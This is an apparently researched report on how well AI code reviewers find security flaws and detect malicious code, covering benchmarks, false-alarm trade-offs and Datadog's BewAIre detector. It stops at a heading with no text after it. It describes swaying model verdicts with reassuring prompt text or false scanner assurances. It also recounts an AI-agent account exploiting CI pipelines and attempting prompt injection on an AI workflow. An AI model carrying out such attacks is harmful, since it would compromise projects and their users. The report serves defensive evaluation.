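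Appen, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, has published a security-only test of 21 models (Sinanan-Singh, 2026, *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*). The models searched 41 small web applications containing 141 known flaws. Two experts had independently listed the vulnerabilities in each application, and a third had settled their disagreements. A finding counted only if the model named the right family of flaw and the right place in the code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.4% of the flaws.

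Recall depended heavily on the type of flaw. Averaged over all 21 models, it was 87% for passwords and keys written into the code, which a simple text search can often find, and 55% for cross-site scripting, where a page displays a visitor's input without making it safe first. It was 29% for ways around a permission check and 18% for mistakes in how an application tracks logged-in users. The test contains few flaws of each type, so these averages are rough. The applications were also built for security exercises, and some contain revealing variable names and comments, which could make the flaws easier to find than in ordinary code.

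Semgrep, another vendor, reports similar results for permission flaws in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. It tested models on a flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request, and the best model without special tooling found 38.2% of these flaws. Permission flaws were very common among Airbnb's tickets, so a model with a good overall score on a public test may still be weak where a web company most needs help.

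### Reviewing the same code twice

A reviewer may miss a flaw by chance, in which case a second run might catch it, or because it has a blind spot, in which case more runs won't help. If a model had a 50% chance of catching each flaw on every run, five runs would find about 97% of them, compared with 50% if it caught the same half every time.

In a CRBugBench experiment, five copies of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each change separately, and another agent merged their findings into one review. Recall on bugs that people had missed rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, at more than five times the cost. The merging agent may have dropped some correct findings or ranked them too low to count, but the small gain still suggests that most of the missed bugs were ones the model consistently misses.

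Pooling has worked better elsewhere. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Combining each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models. A pool that keeps everything any run reported can't lose a correct finding, but someone then has to check a longer list.

Snyk (2026), which sells a rule-based scanner, measured how much AI reviewers' findings change from one run to the next. It had five configurations of Claude models examine ten small JavaScript projects five times each with the same prompt, then compared their reports with 44 findings from its own scanner. Counting each configuration separately, the models reported 161 distinct problems that were not among the scanner's findings. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 in all five.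 The findings that matched the scanner's were much more consistent, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs.

Part of this contrast comes from how Snyk counted. A report matched the list if it named the right type of vulnerability anywhere in the project, while an unmatched report counted as repeated only if it named the same file and line. Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort reported 60 of the unmatched problems, 37 of which appeared only once. Opus 4.6 at medium effort reported five, all of which appeared at least twice.

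Snyk's scanner is not a reliable test of which reports were right, and two of Snyk's examples show that repetition across model runs isn't either. In one project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker tamper with database commands. The function only printed the command and never sent it to a database, so all 25 reports were wrong. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that the scanner had missed, and Snyk accepts that the flaw was probably real.

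An AI reviewer can also miss the same flaws consistently. On the largest project, Opus 4.6 at high effort gave almost the same answer in all five runs, and each time it missed every listed flaw that could let a user reach files outside the intended folder. A team that checked only for consistency would have rated that reviewer highly.

### Asking a different model

If a model's misses are mostly blind spots, a different model might catch some of them. Echo, a company whose product runs several models together, has published a result that supports this idea. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and obvious errors, 121 possible issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two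 models, and one by all three.

The models missed flaws for different reasons. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes a flaw that could crash a service, which only Mythos reported. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for another kind of attack.

The count probably overstates how different the models' abilities are. Smith notes that each model ran only once on each project. In Snyk's test, half of the unmatched reports disappeared when the same model looked again, so two runs of one model might also have overlapped little. Many of the 121 may also not be real vulnerabilities, and a false alarm that only one model raises increases the apparent disagreement without improving coverage. The models rated 55 of the 121 High or Critical. Echo tried to exploit each of those and confirmed 31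 as High, according to Mitchell (2026) in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. Of the other 24, 13 did not work at all and 11 did less damage than the model had said. GLM-5.3, one of the three models under test, wrote the trial exploits.

In *beyond fable*, the security consultancy SRLabs ran four models across two code bases. Only two of the 53 categories of vulnerability they reported appeared in all four models' reports. The comparison is limited because SRLabs counted categories without confirming the flaws, and one model examined only one of the code bases.

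Tests on confirmed flaws show more overlap. In CRBugBench, a team that switched from any other model to Opus 5 would have lost at most 1.2% of the bugs, although other switches lost up to 8.9%. In SecPRBench, GPT-6 sol missed only four of the flaws that its predecessor had found (see the previous section). A strong model seems to catch nearly everything that a weaker one catches when both review the same small change containing a confirmed bug. Their lists diverge when they search a whole project, perhaps because each follows different leads through much more code.

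Yang and colleagues also merged reviews from three different models into one, which found 52.8% of the escaped bugs. Three merged reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 53.6%, so using different models had no measurable benefit over running one model repeatedly. Different models might still help in whole-project searches, where Echo found so little overlap, but a team can't assume that two AI reviewers check a pull request independently. To measure the benefit of a second reviewer, a team can test both on its own known flaws and count how many the second catches among those the first missed.

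### When the words around the code change the verdict

The same model can also give a different verdict on the same code when the surrounding text changes. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. The models had to label functions as safe or vulnerable, and the main set contained 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each. The researchers kept the code fixed and changed a sentence or two of the prompt, using information a reviewer might ordinarily receive. In one test, they described the code's author as either a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. In another, they stressed the consequences of either holding up safe code or missing a flaw. In a third, they told the model that an earlier automated check had found the code either safe or vulnerable.

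The table gives the effect on recall in percentage points for five of the models. A positive number means the model found more flaws with the alarming text than with the reassuring text.

| Model | Author's seniority | Stated consequences | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +18 | +35 | +41 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 | +30 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +20 | +4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | +21 | −9 |
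| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +14 | +28 |

Only the stated consequences shifted all eight models in the same direction. The reassuring version lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the alarming version made hardly any difference. A well-meant line in a reviewer's instructions about not delaying developers may therefore greatly reduce recall.

A small average effect can hide many changed verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 12 vulnerable functions only when the code's author was junior and another 15 only when the author was senior. The author's seniority therefore changed its verdict on 27 functions, but the total it caught differed by only three.

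The alarming text did not make the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. False alarms rose about as much as recall did, and precision in the seniority test stayed between 49% and 55%. Half of the functions in this set were vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would have given a precision of 50%. The models were close to guessing, which may have made them easier to sway. An agent that can explore the whole repository might be harder to sway, but this experiment did not test one. Verdicts on flaws that require reasoning about the program's behaviour were about twice as sensitive to the author's seniority as verdicts on flaws with a recognisable pattern.

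Many pipelines pass a scanner's results to the AI reviewer as evidence, and those results are sometimes wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how such errors affect reviewers. Liu and Gao built a simple analyser that listed the risky operations in a function and the checks that protected them. They showed its notes to eleven model configurations, sometimes after altering them. The altered notes gave either a false assurance, reporting a missing check as present, or a false alarm, reporting an existing check as missing. The researchers compared each kind with true notes about the same operations, so that only the correctness of the notes differed.

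One DeepSeek model recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. For four of seven models tested later, the drop was between 13 and 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. On repaired functions, they raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led the model to look for the check and find it. The models seldom looked when a note described the code as safe. False assurances did not mislead two configurations that called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, but these configurations also called most of the repaired code vulnerable.

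This differs from what Shahriar and colleagues observed. If a note merely made a model more or less willing to raise a warning, false alarms should have done about as much harm as false assurances. Liu and Gao confirmed the imbalance on seven models that they had not used before. Their notes were artificial, and each model saw one function at a time, so the size of the effect in a working pipeline remains unknown. But authors make such assurances by accident too. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, and every model approved it. (A later section deals with authors who mislead a reviewer on purpose.)

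Correct notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance. A team that adds scanner output to the prompt may therefore gain little, and the model may repeat the scanner's mistakes. Telling the model to distrust the notes did not reliably help either. The best such instruction worked on the first set of functions but failed on the next.

A separate checking step did help. Before the review began, the model checked each note against the code, and the reviewer then saw which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Liu and Gao advise teams to check above all a tool's statements that code is safe, since the reviewer is least likely to check those itself.

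## Setting the balance between missed flaws and false alarms

A team can make a reviewer report problems more or less readily without changing the model. Teams mostly do this by setting a cut-off on the model's confidence, rewording its instructions, or limiting the number of comments. A reviewer that reports more readily usually finds more real flaws but also raises more false alarms.

### Cut-offs, instructions and comment limits

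A confidence cut-off hides any finding that the model rates below a chosen figure, such as the 70% in Airbnb's prompt. It works as intended only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the findings it rates at 70% are correct. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) examined calibration in a related task, where models judge the security of code they wrote themselves. It covered 36,000 pieces of code from three models. Calibration was worse for whole repositories than for self-contained programs. Changing the prompt helped little, while checks that ran the code helped more. A team is therefore safer choosing its cut-off by testing on known flaws than by taking the model's percentages literally.

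Instructions can have a large effect on this balance. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI steers its reviewer with guidelines that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. In the standard CRBugBench prompt, Yang and colleagues told agents to report only important findings. When they encouraged thoroughness instead, bug detection improved by up to 5.8% and reviews cost about 10% more.

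A comment limit matters only if the reviewer would otherwise exceed it. Of the bugs that people had missed, Claude Opus 5 found 36.2% with its first comment, 55.4% with its first three, 64.2% with five and 68.6% with ten. GPT-5.5 gained less than one percentage point between five comments and ten, because it averaged fewer than three findings per review. A limit also hides fewer bugs when the reviewer ranks its findings well. Across the models, 89% of all the bugs that the agents found were in their top three comments, so Yang and colleagues suggest asking for a comprehensive list and then ranking it by severity.

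Some changes to an AI reviewer improve both recall and precision. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), four models criticised and revised their own reviews of 174 code changes with known defects. All four then found more of the defects, and a larger share of their comments was useful. The first version, *CR-Bench* (2026), tested two models and found that the same technique increased noise, so the benefit may depend on the model. Even the best systems in the newer test found only about a third of the defects.

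### Who pays for each error

The developer who receives a false alarm pays for it immediately. The cost of a missed flaw usually falls later, on the software's users and on whoever has to deal with the breach. Trębacz and colleagues weigh these costs with a formula for the net benefit of a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The benefit is positive when the probability that the finding is correct exceeds

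(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

As an invented example, suppose that checking a finding takes 15 minutes and that a false alarm wastes another 15 by interrupting work. If catching a serious vulnerability saves ten hours, the finding is worth posting when it has at least a 5% chance of being right. If catching a minor problem saves only 20 minutes, the finding needs at least an 86% chance. A single cut-off of 70% would hide many serious findings worth checking and let through minor ones that aren't worth the time.

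The formula treats each comment separately, but each false alarm does more harm when there are many of them, because developers who see too many stop reading the comments.

### A worked example

This example is also invented. A reviewer examines 10,000 changes, of which 20 contain a flaw. At its first setting, it has a recall of 60% and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless changes. A quieter setting lowers these figures to 40% and 0.5%. Each warning takes 15 minutes to check.

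| | First setting | Quieter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 12 | 8 |
| Flaws missed | 8 | 12 |
| False alarms | about 200 | about 50 |
| Precision | 6% | 14% |
| Passed changes that contain a flaw | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Time spent checking warnings | 53 hours | 14.5 hours |

At the first setting, the reviewer missed 40% of the flaws, even though only 0.08% of the changes it passed contained one. The 0.08% figure is so low mainly because 99.8% of the changes had no flaws before review. With flaws this rare, the reviewer would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.12% to reach 50% precision with the same recall.

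To choose between the settings, a team should look at the warnings that only the first one produces. Of these roughly 154 warnings, four are correct, a precision of 2.6%. That is below the 5% break-even point that applies when catching a flaw saves ten hours, so the quieter setting is better, even though the first setting's overall precision of 6% is above that point. If catching a flaw saved 40 hours, the break-even point would be about 1%, and the first setting would be better.

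### How developers respond to AI comments

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the 31,073 comments studied, passed 7.3% to colleagues for discussion and rejected 56.3%. The rejected comments had several kinds of fault.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
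|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen a weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred to write the code differently | 18.3% |
| The suggestion went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

False alarms in the strict sense therefore made up about 24% of all the comments studied. In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads pages of results, and the developer explained that the server prevented it. Many of the other rejected comments were technically right but unwelcome, such as a request for error handling in an early prototype. These classifications rely on what developers wrote, and a developer can be wrong to dismiss a warning.

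The study covers only comments that received a reply, about 9% of those CodeRabbit left in these projects. It leaves out developers who fixed a problem without replying and those who ignored the comment, so the overall acceptance rate could be higher or lower. The data also end in September 2025, and acceptance had been rising by about half a percentage point a month. OpenAI counts code changes instead of replies. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code after 52.7% of comments from OpenAI's reviewer, but the two measures are too different to rank the products.

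Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a team could hide them. The best model identified 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of its predictions of rejection were correct. The researchers consider this good enough for a quality filter, but it would also hide many comments that developers would not reject. Out of 100 comments like those in the study, the filter would hide about 49 of the 56 that developers would reject, along with about 23 of the 44 that they would accept or discuss.

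### Filtering alarms at Tencent

The Chinese technology company Tencent has measured how many real bugs such a filter removes. Its static analyser scans every code commit, and its makers chose to tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing bugs. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), Du, Feng and colleagues collected 433 alarms from the company's advertising business, covering three common types of bug. Developers and reviewers had found that 328 (76%) were false. The share was above 90% when the researchers included records they had discarded because of missing code. Each alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to check, because a second person re-examined any that the first had dismissed.

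The researchers then used language models to judge the alarms. The most effective method, LLM4PFA, combines a model with static analysis. The analysis identifies the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, and the model helps judge whether they can all hold at once. The table compares LLM4PFA with two simpler methods.

| Method and model | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost |
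|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o | 45% | 34% |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 6% |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |

LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would have left developers with about 20 false alarms instead of 328, but it discarded 13 of the 105 real bugs. With GPT-4o, it removed about 13 more false alarms but also discarded 13 more real bugs. At 20 minutes per alarm, the GPT-4o version saves a little over four hours of checking, or about 20 minutes for each extra bug lost, which few teams would accept.

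Tencent expects a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and the only methods that met this target removed about a quarter of the false alarms. Du and colleagues suggest that a filter could replace one of the two rounds of human checking, with some manual review remaining. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also report that the models' written explanations cut the time to check an alarm from about ten minutes to three, which reduces the work false alarms create without discarding any findings.

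### Safe code that looks dangerous

False alarms often occur when code resembles a known vulnerability but has a safeguard that makes it harmless. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a test of such cases, the Deception Benchmark. AWS's *The state of AI for security* gives the example of a web application that uses a visitor's input in a database query. The pattern suggests SQL injection, but the program sends the input separately from the command, so the attack cannot work.

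The benchmark has 14,822 samples, of which 9,695 count towards the score, and about half of those are vulnerable. In 6,988 of the scored samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix. In the other 2,707, the code is the same, and whether it is vulnerable depends on its surroundings, such as a network rule that blocks the attack. AWS created the samples for the test, tried them on leading models, and dropped or made harder those that the models easily judged correctly. Several reviewers checked each label independently, and disputed samples did not count towards the score. A human check of 100 scored samples found no wrong labels.

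Twelve models judged each sample twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that demanded proof that the flaw was exploitable. Each time, they worked in a single pass without tools. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | False alarms, plain prompt | Missed flaws, plain prompt | False alarms, proof required | Missed flaws, proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
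| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |

With the plain prompt, most models flagged nearly everything as vulnerable. Requiring proof reduced false alarms but increased misses for all 12 models. AWS considers error rates below 10% on both measures the minimum for production use, and no model achieved this with either prompt.

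These rates do not predict how often a reviewer will raise false alarms on ordinary pull requests, because the samples are deliberately hard and most real changes do not look like vulnerabilities. The test also leaves out the tools that a working reviewer would have. AWS argues that repeated passes cannot supply understanding that the model lacks, but it did not test this.

The CodeRabbit study suggests access to more information would solve part of the problem. Lin and colleagues attributed 43.0% of the false alarms to a poor grasp of the system's overall design and another 10.3% to code in other files that the reviewer had not seen. But in 43.4% of the false alarms, the reviewer had misunderstood the code under review, and access to more files is less likely to help with that.

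### Agreement between agents is not proof

Keeping only the findings that several agents agree on can still let false alarms through. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a case in which more than 80 agents endorsed a supposed vulnerability in OpenSSL, the encryption library, and all ten agents assigned to review the finding confirmed it. The flaw would have let an attacker learn about an encrypted message from how the software responded to altered copies. Another agent, starting afresh, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The responses that should have differed if the flaw were real were identical, so the vulnerability did not exist.

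Votes help only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. The agents had all made the same wrong assumption about what happens after decryption, so additional votes only repeated the error. Similarly, all 25 runs in Snyk's test reported the same false SQL injection.

Agents can also be wrong when they unanimously reject a reported flaw. In lcms2, a colour-management library, they dismissed a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require an impractically large file. A person overruled them, another agent found that a small file was enough, and the flaw received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

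After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting any vulnerability to maintainers, who already receive many false reports from outsiders. Tests can also be wrong, and one that the agents wrote for another library detected its own calculation instead of a leak in the library. Although a successful attack confirms a flaw, a failed one does not show that the code is safe, so a team that discards every suspected flaw it cannot reproduce will miss some real ones. Agarwal's process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws, and nobody measured how many of the rejected ones were real.

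### Choosing between a quiet reviewer and a noisy one

Trębacz and colleagues argue for a reviewer that raises few false alarms. Developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, so a reviewer that finds fewer flaws may prevent more of them if people act on its reports. OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall for this reason. It says fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, but it gives no figures and does not compare the results with those of a noisier setting.

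A noisy reviewer can be preferable because a quiet one can look much better than it is. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by its comments would have been satisfied. False alarms also prompt complaints, while undiscovered flaws don't, so a team that adjusts its reviewer in response to complaints will keep making it quieter. Vendors' figures can also leave out missed flaws. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than 50% during the security scanner's trial, but does not report how recall changed.

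Products already differ widely in how they balance missed flaws against false alarms. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared several review agents against 1,505 known comments. Claude Code, running either Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, had a recall of 23% to 29% and a precision of 7% to 8%, while OpenAI's Codex had a recall of 5% and a precision of 28%. These precision figures are probably too low, since the list cannot contain every valid comment.

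How many false alarms a team can tolerate depends largely on whether someone has to read the warnings. Tencent's staff check every alarm as part of their job, so a noisy analyser takes up more of their time, but they still look at its findings. A volunteer on an open-source project can ignore the reviewer. A team can post only the strongest findings to the author and send doubtful but serious ones to security engineers, who can test them. It can also use a noisier setting for code that handles logins or payments. OpenAI's reviewer, for example, accepts separate instructions for each repository or package. Before the team makes any setting quieter, an engineer should check a sample of the findings it would hide.

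## Detecting code that was made malicious on purpose

A reviewer can find mistakes by comparing code with good practice, but malicious code may contain none. For example, a program can copy passwords to a stranger's server without having any bugs. The evidence of malice is a difference between what the code does and what its author says it does. The author tries to hide that difference, and honest developers often make changes that look just as alarming. Lamb and colleagues give the example that changes to a permissions system can look the same whether the purpose is maintenance or abuse.

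*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations. The participants found it very hard to judge intent from a single commit (one saved set of changes), because a malicious one can look like an honest mistake. They suggested also considering the contributor's history and what the change newly allows the software to do, such as open network connections or start other programs. But a good history can mislead, as in the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, where the attacker first won the owner's trust with harmless commits (*S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025).

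A suspected attack also needs a different response from a suspected mistake, because a comment on the pull request could warn the attacker. Datadog's commercial detector alerts security staff instead, according to Qian, Blazquez and Hamsen in *Detect source code attacks with Datadog Code Threat Detection*.

### How Datadog screens its changes

Datadog built BewAIre to detect malicious changes to its own code, which receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. BewAIre combines the changed lines with information such as the author and the type of repository. A language model then labels the change benign or malicious and explains why. If the label is malicious, BewAIre alerts Datadog's security engineers, who decide whether it is a false alarm or an incident.

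An attacker can hide a few harmful lines in a very large routine update, and Datadog found that the model's judgement got worse as changes grew. BewAIre therefore splits a large change into pieces, between files where possible, and judges each piece separately. If the model classifies any piece as malicious, the whole change gets that verdict. This protects recall, but a long change is more likely to cause a false alarm because it has more pieces.

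The first prototype raised false alarms on more than 10% of changes, which would mean about 1,000 a week at the current volume. Lamb and colleagues report that six months of work reduced the rate to 0.03%, or about three a week. They described known false alarms in the model's instructions, excluded patterns they considered safe, and added hundreds of labelled examples to their test set. They also ran the system for several months while security staff checked every alert. The exclusions need checking because an attack that resembles one of them may pass without a warning.

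Doutre and colleagues describe a second stage that Datadog added later. A cheap model first checks each change for anything suspicious. If it finds something, a stronger model uses tools to examine earlier commits, the author's account and any outside packages the change brings in. Costs stay low because most changes never reach the stronger model.

The weakness is that the cheap first-stage model's decision to clear a change is final, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can't recover a missed attack. The first stage did miss some cases, accepting web addresses that imitated Datadog's own because it couldn't look them up. The engineers fixed this with an ordinary program that compares every address in a change with a list of likely imitations.

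### Why accuracy says little about rare attacks

Accuracy is even less informative for detecting attacks than for detecting ordinary flaws, because attacks are rarer. If five of 10,000 changes are malicious, a system that always answers "harmless" is 99.95% accurate. The table compares this system with two hypothetical detectors.

| System | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
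|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "harmless" | 0 of 5 | 0 | no warnings | 99.95% | 50.0% |
| Detector A | 4 of 5 | 3 | 57% | 99.96% | 90.0% |
| Detector B | 4 of 5 | 100 | 4% | 98.99% | 89.5% |

The useless system has higher accuracy than Detector B and almost the same accuracy as Detector A. Balanced accuracy, which Datadog also uses, is the average of the share of malicious changes that a system catches and the share of harmless changes that it passes. The useless system scores poorly on this measure, but A and B score almost the same even though B raises about 33 times as many false alarms, so a team needs to see recall and the number of false alarms separately.

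### What Datadog's figures show

No collection of malicious pull requests existed, so Datadog's staff assembled and labelled their own dataset. The dataset contains real attacks, simulated attacks written by hand or with language models, and harmless changes from Datadog's repositories, including some that look risky. The staff add new examples every week.

On hundreds of these changes, Lamb and colleagues reported an accuracy above 99.3% and a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. The second figure implies a recall of at least 87%, so the system may have missed as many as one malicious change in eight. It did catch every malicious commit linked to known compromises of npm packages in another Datadog collection. (npm is the main public registry, or library, of JavaScript packages.)

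Doutre and colleagues tested the two-stage system on 690 changes. Accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86%, and false alarms fell from 17 to none. These figures imply that total errors fell from 18 to one, so each version missed one attack and the improvement came entirely from removing false alarms. The post does not give the number of malicious changes in the test set, so recall cannot be calculated.

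The 17 false alarms are at least 2.5% of the harmless test changes, about 80 times the 0.03% rate reported earlier. The test set deliberately includes harmless changes that look dangerous, which may explain much of the difference. Datadog had also made the first stage flag changes more readily so that it would miss fewer malicious ones. The result of zero false alarms is also uncertain, because with fewer than 690 harmless changes the Wilson interval extends to a rate of about 0.6%. That would be about 60 false alarms a week if everyday changes were as difficult as those in the test.

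### The campaign of early 2026

An automated campaign tested the detector in practice. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes an account that presented itself as an AI agent and opened 16 pull requests across several organisations between February 27 and March 2, 2026. It tried to make the projects' pipelines run its code, and succeeded in five of the seven repositories it targeted, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

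BewAIre flagged both of the pull requests that the account opened at Datadog. The table shows what happened on February 27.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The attacker opens the first pull request |
| 5:26:42 | The pipeline runs the attacker's command, which fails |
| 5:26:58 | Datadog receives BewAIre's alert |
| 5:44:30 | The attacker opens a second pull request |
| 5:44:45 | The pipeline runs the new command |
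| 5:46:45 | The attacker adds a harmless commit on a separate branch |
| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix for the weakness |

BewAIre's first alert arrived 33 seconds after the pull request, but the pipeline had run the attacker's command after 17 seconds. The attacker's second attempt worked, even though Datadog had received the first alert 18 minutes earlier. BewAIre only raised alerts, and the pipeline did not wait for its results. To prevent the damage, the pipeline would have to hold every automated step until the detector had cleared the pull request. That would delay every honest contributor too, and the attack would still get through if the detector missed it.

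Other safeguards limited the harm. Datadog requires a pull request for any change to a project's main code, restricts who can alter the tags that mark releases, and prevents automated workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The exploited workflow could write to the repository, but these rules kept the attacker from changing the main code or the releases. Hamsen and colleagues also confirmed that no critical secrets were at risk. By contrast, InfoQ reports that the attacker used a stolen credential to push commits directly to the repository of Trivy, a security scanner, and deleted 178 releases.

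Datadog's staff then examined the change, found the weakness in the workflow, and used the audit logs to establish what the attacker had done. The fix came about 11 hours after the first pull request according to Datadog's timeline, or nine according to InfoQ. Later that morning, the same account tried prompt injection against another of Datadog's AI workflows but failed.

The detector raised the alert quickly, but the attack was not hard to recognise. The account was seven days old and had an empty profile, and the harmful command was in the change itself. The campaign provides little evidence about whether the detector would catch an attacker who spends months building a reputation, as the one behind XZ Utils did.

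### Thirteen models on Python packages

Attackers also publish harmful packages for developers to install, and researchers have far more examples of these than of malicious pull requests. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with several kinds of prompt. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. The models' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99.

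Most of the errors were false alarms. Recall fell below 50% in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and settings, while precision fell below 50% in 51% of them. Adding worked examples to a plain request reduced the average F1 from 0.74 to 0.23, and several models then did no better than if they had called every package malicious.

To save money, the researchers ran this test on only ten malicious and 93 harmless packages from the full collection of 4,070, using one file from each. A model that caught all ten malicious packages could still have a true recall as low as 72%. The test had about nine harmless packages for every malicious one, while Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, has about 73. A model that caught all ten and wrongly flagged ten of the 93 would have a precision of 50% in the test, but about 11% at PyPI's ratio. Most of the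 models were also small, and none was among the leading models of late 2026.

In a second test, the models had to identify which of 47 known signs of malice each of the collection's 370 malicious packages contained. On average, they found 41% of the signs, and 70% of those they reported were present. They were best at finding signs that were recognisable pieces of code, such as one that runs a system command. They often missed signs that depend on outside knowledge or on the author's purpose, such as a name that imitates a popular package. They also mistook ordinary installation and network code for attacks.

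A correct verdict can therefore come with a poor explanation. This matters for a system like Datadog's, where the written reason helps responders decide what to investigate. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to select packages for human review and giving analysts other tools to check popularity and reputation. BewAIre's second stage already looks up some of this information.

### MalTotal in the laboratory and on GitHub

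*MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that first finds operations attacks commonly need, such as network access or running a command. It then extracts the code that leads to each operation, and a model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether the extract is malicious. In one test, this reduced the amount of text the model had to process by 94%. Recall on Python was also higher, at 96.9% compared with 91.2% when the model read whole suspicious files.

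| Language | Malicious samples | Harmless samples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3,188 | 3,256 | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| JavaScript | 3,438 | 6,107 | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Go | 80 | 80 | 95.9% | 87.5% |
| Java | 75 | 75 | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| PHP | 143 | 143 | 98.5% | 90.2% |

MalTotal missed attacks whose harmful part lay outside the code it examined, for example in another package or a separate script. It also can't follow a program from one language into another. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results, because on 260 malicious packages published after the model's release, recall was about four points lower for Python and about four higher for JavaScript.

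Zhao and colleagues then ran MalTotal on about 120,000 GitHub repositories at a cost of $338. It flagged 1,553, and two security researchers reviewed each one independently, with a third settling disagreements. The reviewers confirmed 564 as malicious and dismissed 502 as false alarms, many of them legitimate tools for remote administration or system monitoring. They excluded the other 487 because those repositories were openly described as intended for penetration testing, security research or malware collection.

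Precision in this run was 36% if only the confirmed cases count as correct, or 68% if the excluded cases do too. Both figures are far below those in the table, even though MalTotal's false-alarm rate was only about 0.4% on GitHub, compared with about 4% on the Python test. Precision fell because malicious code was much rarer on GitHub. It would probably be lower still on ordinary projects, because Zhao and colleagues chose repositories with signs of faked popularity, which are more likely to be malicious.

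The 487 exclusions relied heavily on project descriptions. A tool for testing security and a tool for breaking in may contain the same code, and the researchers used the descriptions to tell them apart, but a dishonest author can describe a break-in tool as a security-testing tool.

### Attacks that nobody has found

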